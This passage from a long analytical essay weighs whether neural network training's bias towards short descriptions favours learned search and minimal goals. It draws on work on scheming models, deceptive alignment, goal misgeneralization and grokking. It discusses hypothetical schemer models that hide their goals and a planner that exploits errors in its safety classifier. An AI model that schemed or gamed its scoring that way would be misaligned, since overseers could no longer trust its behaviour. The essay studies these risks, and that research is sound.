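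A model still has to understand honesty to imitate an honest model. The relevant comparison is therefore how many extra parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once a model has both concepts, pursuing wabi-sabi need not take noticeably more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

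To estimate the largest possible difference, he imagines the model's concepts as entries in a database and the goal as the address of one entry. Even with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, an efficient set of addresses averages no more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, and the best goal for a non-schemer has an address of average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of a trillion-parameter model.

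Whether 50 parameters is a trivial saving depends on why training favours short descriptions. On the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling, a shorter algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which raises the reward. Fifty extra parameters in a trillion would raise it very little, so their small number would be a good explanation for the absence of minimal goals. But in Wentworth's argument from volume, freeing 50 bits multiplies the number of parameter settings that implement a policy by 2^50, however large the network is, so the size of the saving cannot explain why minimal goals are absent.

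Volume need not single out hydrogen, though. A goal with a 10-bit address leaves 40 more bits free than one with a 50-bit address, so it has 2^40 times the volume. But there can also be 2^40 times as many goals with 50-bit addresses, which would make the total volumes of the two groups equal. A participant in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* made the related point that a program can be very short if it leaves its goal unspecified and uses whatever random values were in the goal's place when training began.

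If schemers fill most of the volume, the argument predicts a goal with no special connection to training, which might involve hydrogen or something that takes much longer to specify. That goal might also change during training. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that if the goals of making paperclips and making staples motivate the same good behaviour, nothing obvious prevents training from changing one into the other.

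### The goal slot

These estimates treat the goal as a separate component with its own length. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls this component a "goal slot" and the rest of the model a "goal-pursuing engine". If the division is clean, training can replace the goal in the slot and the engine will pursue the new one just as well. In a messy model, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no sharp line between what the model values and what it can do.

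Carlsmith suspects that people fall somewhere between explicit reasoning and local heuristics. They can reason their way through a task they have never done before, but they also reach for a cookie they didn't want until they passed the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. Carlsmith expects pressure for flexibility to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure for speed within a limited range of situations to favour local heuristics. Even somewhat superhuman AI systems would probably keep some local heuristics.

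He illustrates the mixing of values and abilities with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Turning Fred into Bob would require changing many of his habits and reactions as well as his purpose. If a network's values and abilities are mixed in this way, its goal has no separate length to minimise, and Hubinger's comparison of objectives leaves out much of the difference between models.

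Belrose and Pope reject the goal slot more firmly. They argue that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts, and they cite Millidge on the drawbacks of keeping a system ready for every possible goal. They see goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. An AI system first learns heuristics for particular situations, and people may then find it convenient to summarise the result as a goal.

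They add that a system's explicit internal objective need not be the goal its behaviour serves. In their example of a hospital planner, a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is very large, they expect the system to pick plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as having staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because such a plan would not resemble what the classifier learned to score as safe. The example is hypothetical, and a planner that knew more about the world might find other ways to lower the score, but it shows that a short inner objective can produce behaviour that no equally short goal describes.

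Doubts about the goal slot weaken both the case for minimal goals and the original argument for learned search, because the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective. A critic who thinks that networks have no such objective has already rejected mesa-optimizers, and cannot count the absence of minimal goals as independent evidence against them.

### Fixed goals and goal generators

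Wentworth's prediction is less extreme than hydrogen. In the August 2022 discussion, he guessed that human values come from some tens of simple proxies (rough stand-ins for what evolution selected for) and that trained networks would probably have fewer. He called the figure of tens a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from plausible assumptions, and did not list the proxies. His requirement of a nearly perfect training score rules out hydrogen as the goal of a network that does not scheme, unless hydrogen happens to track the reward.

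Quintin Pope replied that a compact network could have a goal generator instead of a fixed goal. The generator would take in the present situation and produce the objective to pursue there. One generator can replace many stored goals, just as one search procedure can replace many stored plans. Pope compared this to a language model, which can produce any number of sentences without being a collection of sentences.

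Suppose a network meets 1,000 kinds of situation, each with its own 20-bit goal. Listing the goals would take 20,000 bits. A 3,000-bit generator would be much shorter, but a single fixed goal would take only 20 bits. Compression favours the generator only if using it saves more than 2,980 bits elsewhere, for example by removing the need for machinery that derives a suitable aim for each situation from the fixed goal. Pope's reply therefore shows that compression is compatible with goals that vary by situation, but not that compression favours them.

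Another participant thought the disagreement was largely about words. Someone who wants to win will try to checkmate in chess and to score in football. One can call this a single goal with two local versions, or a generator with two outputs. The difference should show in unfamiliar situations, where a fixed goal would keep behaviour directed at the same end, while a generator might produce an aim that nobody could have predicted from its other aims.

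Alex Turner, who had started the discussion, argued that people are the one known example of general intelligence and that they do not search in every situation for the best way to satisfy a simple objective. He accepted that brains surely have different learning biases from artificial networks. Wentworth pointed out that people can take on fairly arbitrary goals and work out how to achieve them. People thus fit his broad sense of search quite well, but they are poor evidence for a fixed and simple goal. They fit the hydrogen prediction even worse because, as Carlsmith notes, human goals are intelligibly related to reproductive fitness. Some tens of proxies may well be enough to generate those goals, but nobody in the discussion offered a way to count the proxies.

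### Running right

The best-known experiments on learned goals used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skill on the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

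"Move right" is presumably shorter than "find the coin", because the agent does not need to recognise a coin. The result therefore looks like evidence for minimal goals. To test whether the agents had instead learned to run towards the wall at the end, the researchers made that wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and carried on through every time.

However, a little contrary evidence was enough to train agents out of the simple goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

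An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, so little reward was at stake in the 2% case. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the difference could come simply from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If random levels make up 2% of training, an agent with the 59.13% success rate misses the coin in about 41% of them and loses about 0.8% of the available reward. A loss of that size was apparently enough for training to remove much of the simpler behaviour, which suggests at most a modest preference for short goals.

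Training replaced the simple behaviour with ordinary coin-seeking, though many stranger goals also fit a training set with a few randomly placed coins, such as "go to the coin if it is in one of the places where it has been before, and otherwise run right". A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that training could have produced one of these goals, which are much more complex than coin-seeking. Training therefore seems to favour short goals among those that earn full reward. This supports the kind of graded preference for simplicity that the 2019 argument needs.

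Such proxies may have explanations other than description length. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features, or because it comes up more often than the reward. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. Sometimes they also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

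The goal "collect keys" is no shorter than "open chests", and the researchers suggest that the agents learned it partly because of frequency. They describe the agents as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is not a minimal goal.

In a fourth experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line lay in the way. "Yellow thing" and "diagonal line" are about equally short in English, but a single pixel can show colour and not shape, so yellow is probably the simpler feature for a network. The result therefore fits a preference for simple goals only if we measure simplicity by how the network encodes what it sees.

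### Inferring a goal

The experiments also require a decision about when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. For the path τ that an agent takes, they calculate

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where R runs over possible goals, p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would take the path, and η(R) is the probability assigned to that goal in advance. They compare the total with the corresponding figure for "devices", policies that simply follow fixed rules. The path counts as goal-directed if the first figure is higher.

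In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% of goal-directedness to a path that led reliably to the goal's former location. It gave about 7% to a memorized route that failed when the starting point moved. These results match most people's judgement. But the researchers had to choose η, and they considered only goals of reaching a particular square. If η favours short goals, the test will tend to find short goals, so it cannot independently show that training prefers them. The researchers acknowledge that a useful η is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical for complex environments.

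Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine behavioural and internal-state tests and conclude that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their conclusion may be too strong for comparisons within one experiment, since running through the permeable wall is evidence against the goal of reaching that wall. It is a more serious problem for claims about which goal a network has in general, because several descriptions can fit all the observed behaviour.

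### A maze network with two aims

Looking inside a network can narrow the choice of descriptions. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, the agents learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner made them more likely to seek it, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

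*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents, which was trained in mazes with the cheese inside a five-by-five region. The agent reached the cheese in practically every training episode. Going to the cheese would always have earned the reward, and going to the corner would often have missed it, but the agent learned both goals. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The paper concludes that the agent pursues several goals depending on context.

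Researchers identified eleven channels in a maze-solving network that track where the cheese is, and could partly control the network by changing them. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post on the same work, the network has 3.5 million parameters, and changing one activation out of tens of thousands can attract it to a chosen nearby square. This works reliably for squares in the upper right of the maze but less so elsewhere.

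Turner found that the two aims could also be adjusted separately. Subtracting the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze made it ignore the cheese. Adding a different set of activations drew it towards the top right-hand corner. The two changes could be combined only to a limited extent.

These interventions give some support to the idea of a goal slot, since small changes redirect the network and it still finds its way through the maze. But a channel that tracks the cheese may represent the cheese's location rather than a goal of reaching it. Changing the channel would then give the network false information, and the mouse would move just as it would if its goal had changed. The pull towards the corner also shows that the cheese channels do not fully determine where the mouse goes.

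A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, extended the work to mazes with several targets. It found that the network selects among them mainly by spatial gating. Regions of strongly negative activation mark places of interest, and the activation there rises as the agent collects the objects. Like Pope's generator, this one mechanism produces different aims as the situation changes. But it is weak evidence against minimal goals, because the training also involved several targets.

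The network with two aims is stronger evidence, since a single aim would have earned the full reward. In his full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith finds models with mixed motives fairly plausible. Strong selection for reward should weaken any motive that reduces reward. His example is a model trained to get gold coins that also likes gold things in general, and wastes time on gold cupcakes. Motives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training can survive together, although a preference for simplicity might gradually remove the unnecessary ones.

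In the maze network, the corner and the cheese were close together during training, so heading for the corner first would usually have made the route only slightly longer. It may even have helped, because the corner is a good first guess about where the cheese will be and takes little computation to find. Any preference for a single short goal in this training was too weak to remove a useful habit that was not part of the shortest goal.

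## The reply that the pressure is only partial

A defender of the compression argument can admit that networks are not ideal compressors. Simplicity is one of several influences on training, alongside accuracy, speed and ease of learning. If the pressure towards short descriptions is moderate, training may produce the large savings in length but not the small ones. Search could be a large saving, because one procedure replaces many separate rules, while turning a good approximation into an exact algorithm might save very little. *Risks from Learned Optimization* allows for this reply with its qualifier "all else being equal". Such a moderate pressure resembles what Wilson (2025), in *Position*, calls a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions without excluding the rest.

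The Sokoban planner and the LSTM letter-counter fit the reply well, since both learned a general method that stops short of exactness.

### A weighted trade-off

MDL gives a bit of model the same weight as a bit of data. To represent partial pressure, suppose that training instead minimises

D + w · M,

where M is the number of bits in the model, D the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model, and w a weight. MDL sets w to 1, and a learner with w = 0 ignores length altogether. If one model is B bits shorter than another but needs C more bits for the data, the shorter model wins only if w · B > C. This is the earlier condition for a short candidate to win, with its disadvantage now measured as a loss of fit.

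Suppose three networks could do the same task, with these invented figures:

| Network | Model bits | Data bits | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of heuristics | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Approximate search | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Exact algorithm | 1,800 | 1,500 | 2,040 |

An exact algorithm can fit the data worse than an approximation if it needs more steps than the network has layers, or if the data contain mistakes that the approximation has learned to reproduce. Here, replacing the heuristics with search removes 3,000 model bits and adds 300 data bits, so it lowers the weighted total when w is above 0.1. Replacing that search with the exact algorithm removes another 200 model bits and adds 200 data bits, so it lowers the total only when w is above 1. At any weight between 0.1 and 1, training would produce search without exactness, as claimed in the reply.

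If the labels on the last two rows are swapped, the same weights produce an exact algorithm and no search. The outcome depends on how much fit each change loses per model bit saved, and the reply works only if search loses less. No one seems to have measured both savings on the same task.

The exact, hand-built letter-counter was about 2,000 bits shorter than the best trained LSTM under the researchers' encoding, with almost the same error. If the LSTM fitted the sample better by, say, 10 bits, the exact counter would still win at any weight on length above 0.005, yet conventional training did not find it. However, many of those 2,000 bits may specify decimal places that hardly affect what the network does, so the real saving could be much smaller. On Dyck-2, the inexact network was shorter than the exact one.

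The figures for search are less reliable. The maze calculation used invented numbers, and the Sokoban estimate compared a solver with stored solutions, not with heuristics. The saving per bit of lost fit also need not improve in a larger environment. A defender can point out that search in a rich environment might save millions of bits, whereas counting letters is a tiny task, but a larger environment also offers more chances to lose accuracy.

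### Volume as a measure of length

The weight w has no definite meaning until someone chooses a code for the model. Wentworth's appeal to parameter space supplies one. If P is the probability that a network with randomly set parameters computes a particular function, that function gets a code of log₂(1/P) bits. A function that fills 1/1,024 of parameter space therefore gets 10 bits.

If training drew random settings until one fitted the data, the chance of reaching each function that fits would be proportional to its share of the space of settings, and every extra bit of code would halve that chance. Gradient descent works differently, but *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which the two procedures reached particular functions with roughly similar probabilities.

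Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters, makes the idea of volume more precise. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose average loss is within ε of the best. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly changing factor, this volume is proportional to

ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient (and no longer the pressure, as in the earlier model). An ordinary weight, for which the loss grows with the square of any displacement, adds 1/2 to λ. A weight that can move freely without changing the predictions adds nothing.

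With n training examples, a learner cannot reliably detect differences in average loss much smaller than 1/n. It therefore only needs to specify its solution to that precision, which takes about λ log n. Adding the cost of the data gives the free-energy formula:

n · L + λ · log n,

where L is the average loss per example. A Bayesian learner, which weights every setting by its prior probability and its fit to the data, concentrates on regions where this sum is lowest. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, built a two-part code in the style of MDL from the same ingredients, and its length exceeds the ideal by λ log n to leading order. With a million examples, an ordinary weight costs about 10 bits.

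Suppose one region of parameter space has a learning coefficient 100 lower than another, but its loss is 0.01 bits per example higher. The simpler region wins up to roughly 174,000 examples, and the more accurate one wins beyond that. If both have the same loss, the simpler region wins at every dataset size.

The volume argument and the formula both fix w, which is 1 in the code that volume defines. So a defender who relies on volume, as Wentworth does, cannot also attribute the missing exact algorithms to weak pressure. He would have to say that exact algorithms occupy little volume, or that gradient descent differs from random sampling in a way that matters.

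Exact algorithms may well occupy little volume, because volume does not measure program length. If a procedure repeats a 200-bit step fifty times, a program might need only 220 bits, because it can store the step once and loop. An ordinary fifty-layer network has separate weights in every layer, so it must encode the step fifty times, which takes 10,000 bits. Search procedures usually contain such loops too.

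The code of Urdshals and colleagues depends on the architecture in the same way, because the sender and the receiver must both know the architecture in advance. In their experiments on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, models with a higher estimated learning coefficient were generally harder to compress, for example by storing each weight less precisely. This is good support for the coefficient as a measure of how much information the weights hold, but it doesn't show how long a program would have to be to do the same job as the model.

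The learning coefficient can even favour the longer of two programs. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) studied simple idealised computers that sometimes misread their instructions, which lets programs vary continuously, as a network's weights do. They found that two programs with identical outputs can have different geometry, so a Bayesian learner may prefer one to the other. Programs that correct errors as they run can have lower coefficients.

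For example, suppose that misreading any one of a program's 100 instructions spoils its answer. The loss grows with the square of the misreading rate, so each instruction adds 1/2 and the coefficient is 50. Another version runs the computation three times and takes a majority vote, so spoiling the answer takes two misreadings. The loss then grows with the fourth power of the misreading rate, and each of the 100 instructions adds 1/4. The vote needs 20 unprotected instructions, which add 1/2 each, so the total is 35, and the longer, slower program has the lower coefficient. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has established that ordinary network training prefers error correction.

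### What kind of simplicity networks favour

Mingard and colleagues tested the bias directly in small networks. Each network computed one of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible yes-or-no functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions appeared. They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns in its 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

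The researchers could also weaken the bias toward simple functions. In networks built from tanh units, a common smooth component, a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more likely. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the true function was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers varied the bias and saw generalisation change.

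The same experiment shows that a partial preference can easily be too weak. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks with the stronger bias, the probability of each function fell at about the same rate as K increased, so the total probability was spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they held most of the probability.

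Search may face the same problem. Suppose a search procedure is 1,000 bits shorter than each of 2^600 collections of heuristics that fit the data equally well. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, search is 2^1,000 times as likely as any one collection and 2^400 times as likely as all of them together. If it takes two extra bits to halve the probability, search is only 2^500 times as likely as any one collection, and the collections together are 2^100 times as likely as search. A defender of the compression argument therefore has to estimate how many such collections there are as well as how long each one is.

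Lempel–Ziv complexity is also a poor guide to whether a policy comes from a search. A short program that does an exhaustive tree search can generate the list of best moves for every chess position, but the list probably contains few repetitions that a Lempel–Ziv compressor could use. Mingard and colleagues note that other complexity measures give similar results. Still, a network could strongly prefer functions with visible patterns in their outputs without preferring the outputs of short search programs.

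In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. Earlier work had identified ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, as an important source of the simplicity bias. For each task, Teney and colleagues trained a replacement for the ReLU and then used it in new networks.

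On image classification the replacements helped very little. They helped much more when the networks predicted numbers rather than categories, and on 16 tables of real-world data they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. In these cases accuracy often improved because the networks could learn more complex functions. In another test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative.

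Arithmetic is the most relevant case. Addition modulo 27, which keeps only the remainder after division by 27, can be written in one line of code. A network with a replacement for ReLUs learned it about ten times as fast as one with ReLUs. Teney and colleagues also tested a single replacement trained on 22 arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, scoring accuracy or speed relative to the best result for each task. It averaged 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLUs. They attribute the difference to a mismatch between these tasks and the usual bias.

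So networks may miss a short exact algorithm because their bias, however strong, is towards smooth functions. A defender can use this to explain why networks don't learn exact algorithms, but it doesn't help the case for search. A search that returns the best candidate changes its answer abruptly when a different candidate becomes the best, so its policy may be far from smooth.

Marty and colleagues used another measure. They counted the extra bits that a network needs for new examples while it is still learning to use a clue. By this measure, a clue is simple if the network learns to use it from few examples. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. The researchers varied how reliable the colours were and how many watermark patterns a network had to learn, and predicted the amount of data at which it would switch to a different clue. Across these variations, the predicted and observed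 amounts had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms.

This suggests that w was near 1 in these experiments. If w had been 0.1, the networks would have switched with about a tenth as much data. A defender could cite this as evidence of strong pressure toward short solutions, but here "short" means quick for that network to learn. Applying the result to search requires knowing how quickly a network learns to search. The graph experiments described earlier are discouraging, since transformers struggled more as the graphs grew.

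In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two-valued weights on handwritten digits and estimated the complexity of the weights themselves, one four-by-four block at a time. This estimate followed the training error more closely than a purely statistical measure did, and they take this as support for the idea that learning is compression. But the evidence is a correlation, and patterns in such small blocks reveal very little about the procedure a whole network carries out.

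### Compressible policies that do not search

Hubinger argued in a forum post, *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), that simplicity still matters as networks grow, even though a large network has room for complicated policies. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones can do better on new examples. The training data cannot explain the difference, so it must come from the biases of training. If those biases roughly amount to a preference for simplicity, the larger networks have learned something simpler.

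Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, reversed the inference in the comments. He assumed that larger models are more complex and concluded that something else must explain their better performance. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data perfectly, in which case Hubinger's argument would not apply.

John Maxwell objected to the word "simple" because people use it both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions, and a function can be one without being the other. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but isn't smooth. An L2 penalty makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the network smoother. Maxwell also doubted that gradient descent favours short descriptions at all.

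He also argued that even if training favors compressible policies, it doesn't follow that training finds policies that search. Policies that search are compressible, and the policies that training finds may be too, but the two groups need not overlap. Similarly, cats and dogs are both mammals, but seeing a cat is no reason to expect a dog.

The analogy is slightly too strong, because learning that an unknown animal is a mammal does make it more likely to be a dog. Suppose a million policies perform well, 1,000 of them are compressible, and 10 of those search. If training picks a compressible policy at random, the chance of search rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Compressibility is then evidence for search, but search remains unlikely. To argue that search is likely, a defender has to show that a large share of the compressible policies that training can find use search.

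The chess and Sokoban networks suggest some overlap, at least on a generous definition of search. The Sokoban network is recurrent (it feeds its own results back into itself), and Maxwell said he was less confident about recurrent networks. Neither case shows that compression was the cause, since looking ahead also wins more games and solves more puzzles.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a more general reason for caution. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction, which no computer can fully carry out, that uses every program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Sterkenburg points out that any practical method of prediction also favours short descriptions in some code, because one can always design a code with short descriptions for the data to which the method assigns high probability. Saying that a network has a simplicity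 bias therefore means little unless one specifies the code.

Tree search is extremely short in a programming language that has a one-character command for it. Another language could have a one-character command for a particular list of chess heuristics. Both languages are legitimate, and a general preference for short programs does not favour either.

Sterkenburg accepts that the bias Mingard and colleagues found is interesting and may be important, but doubts that it connects networks to a universal standard of simplicity. Their finding isn't trivial, because they used a compressor that nobody had designed to match the networks. But it would support learned search only if search were short by the same measure, which they did not test.

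### The dilemma

A critic can accept that the pressure is partial and still ask when it matters. If search fits the training data better than heuristics do, accuracy alone favours it and the compression argument is unnecessary. If they fit equally well, any weight on brevity above zero favours the shorter policy. But any such weight also favours an exact algorithm over longer rivals that fit equally well, so the size of the weight cannot explain why training produces search and not the exact algorithm.

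That leaves tasks on which search fits somewhat worse, where w has to be large enough for search's shorter length to outweigh its worse fit. The absence of letter-counters suggests that w may be very small in ordinary training. If w were at the illustrative limit of 0.005, a search procedure that needed 1,000 more bits to encode the data would have to be over 200,000 bits shorter than the heuristics. It might be that much shorter in a rich environment, but Wentworth gives no estimate.

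The Sokoban network is the defender's strongest example. A small adjustment to its weights greatly extended its range, so an exact version might have been hardly any shorter, which would explain why training did not produce that saving. But a large transformer lacks both the repeated layers and the limited room that may have led the Sokoban network to develop a compact planner.

A defender could instead say that the pressure is strong but favors what is short in a different code, such as one based on parameter volume or smoothness, in which exact algorithms are long. The compression argument then supports learned search only if search is short in that code, and the loops and abrupt choices in search are reasons to doubt that it is.

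Partial pressure is enough to support the modest 2019 claim, but not Wentworth's. If the pressure is too weak to remove heuristics from arithmetic and chess, he needs a separate reason to think it would remove them from a system's decisions.

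## The reply that the path of training matters

Training may favour short solutions and still never find a particular one, because each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope of the error at the network's current weights. Networks might therefore lack exact algorithms, even short ones, because no series of small improvements leads to them or because training stops too early. If so, their absence is little evidence for or against description-length pressure.

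### Reachability

Hubinger and colleagues discussed this difficulty in 2019 under the name "reachability", which means how hard it is for training to find a given algorithm. Nearly all training methods are local, meaning that they improve a network by making small changes to it. Such a method can produce a search procedure only if performance rises more or less steadily along the way. Training can sometimes get past small dips, but it may never reach an excellent algorithm surrounded by poor ones. They warn that search may have this problem, since a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. The genetic search that never built a stack for matching brackets probably failed for the same reason.

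A simple calculation shows how much longer training can take when a procedure needs several parts at once. Suppose the procedure's effect is the product of its parts' strengths, so that it does nothing if one part is missing. The slope for each part is then proportional to the product of the other parts' strengths. Let every part start at 1% of full strength, and let the benefit of strengthening the whole procedure stay constant. A procedure with one part reaches full strength in about one unit of time, one with two parts takes 4.6, and one with four parts takes about 5,000. This delay would not occur if each part helped separately.

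In the August 2022 discussion, another participant raised a similar concern with Wentworth. Even if training compresses policies, which compact policy emerges may depend on the routes that gradient descent is likely to take. If a system became good at strategic reasoning before it acquired goals that match the reward, it might become a schemer and keep the disorderly goals it already had. This is speculation about a system that nobody has built, but it separates two claims that Wentworth combined: that training compresses policies, and that the result is a search with a few simple objectives.

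### High and low path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger contrasts two views of training. If path dependence is high, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, because what a network learns early affects what it learns later. If it is low, the runs converge on much the same simple solution.

He finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned several copies of the language model BERT on the same data, some copies generalised alike and others very differently. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, one run may succeed while another with an identical set-up learns almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites the rough agreement between gradient descent and random sampling, and grokking, which the next part discusses. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence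 but thought that both were possible, with a continuum between them.

If path dependence is low, researchers can compare finished models by their simplicity and speed. If it is high, they have to ask how many changes it takes to reach a model and how much each change improves performance. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post, discusses whether training has a "closed form" bias, meaning a rule for telling which of two finished models is more likely from the models alone, such as "the shorter one". Without such a rule, researchers would have to work out what a network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns next given those parts, and so on to the end.

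Wentworth's argument from volume is a closed-form argument that assumes low path dependence, which Carlsmith doubted for goals. Someone who explains the absence of exact algorithms by high path dependence therefore rejects the assumption that justified using shortness to predict what training produces.

The post takes no side, but it lists mechanisms that would make the path matter more or less. A feature that needs many sequential steps is hard to learn if the steps are useless separately. Features learned early can also remove the gradient toward others, because a network that already does well on a task has little error left to reduce. The path would matter less if a more efficient circuit formed late in training and replaced the earlier ones. Commenters expected path dependence to vary between training processes. Exact algorithms could therefore be hard to reach while search is easy to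 reach, but anyone who claims this has to give reasons for thinking that search is easy to reach.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. This is the best evidence that a compact solution can emerge late in training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it for 40,000 passes on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, or about 3,830. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

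By then it was adding numbers as rotations around circles, the method that GPT-J and other language models carry out imprecisely. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency can separate the answers poorly: with k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When the researchers removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

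So a network can learn a short general rule instead of a table, which counts against the objection's claim that networks lack exact algorithms. This evidence is limited because the task has no inputs beyond the 12,769 pairs, so nobody can check whether the rule holds far outside the training range, where the trained letter-counter failed.

The network learned gradually, even though its test accuracy jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed when restricted to the five frequencies, and how much worse it performed when they were removed. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump. The network first memorized the training pairs, then built the rotation method alongside the memorized answers, and finally lost the memorized answers under weight decay, the L2 penalty on large weights. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase. In these experiments, networks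 trained without regularization did not grok, although other researchers have argued that grokking can occur without an explicit penalty.

The rotation method was therefore reachable in the sense of 2019, even though memorization had already brought the training error close to zero.

### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the order of events by the sizes of the weights. The network minimises

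prediction error + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of its weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its prediction error by becoming more confident, which normally takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit, meaning an internal mechanism of the network, is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then shifts weight to the general circuit.

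To test whether these ingredients suffice, they built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that was right everywhere and one that was right only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table affected the output. They made the general table slow to learn by writing its strength as a product of two numbers, as in the calculation above. The simulation reproduced the delay. Performance on new examples never improved when the general table was less efficient, and it improved without delay when both tables were equally fast to learn. In this account, efficiency determines whether the network generalises, and learning speed determines when. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also treats grokking as a competition between the timescales of memorization and generalisation.

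The theory also implies that a memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to change for nearly every new example, while a general circuit's efficiency stays the same. At some critical size the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on a much smaller set, and they observed this "ungrokking". Near the critical size, they found a network that generalized late and only partly, with 83% accuracy on new examples.

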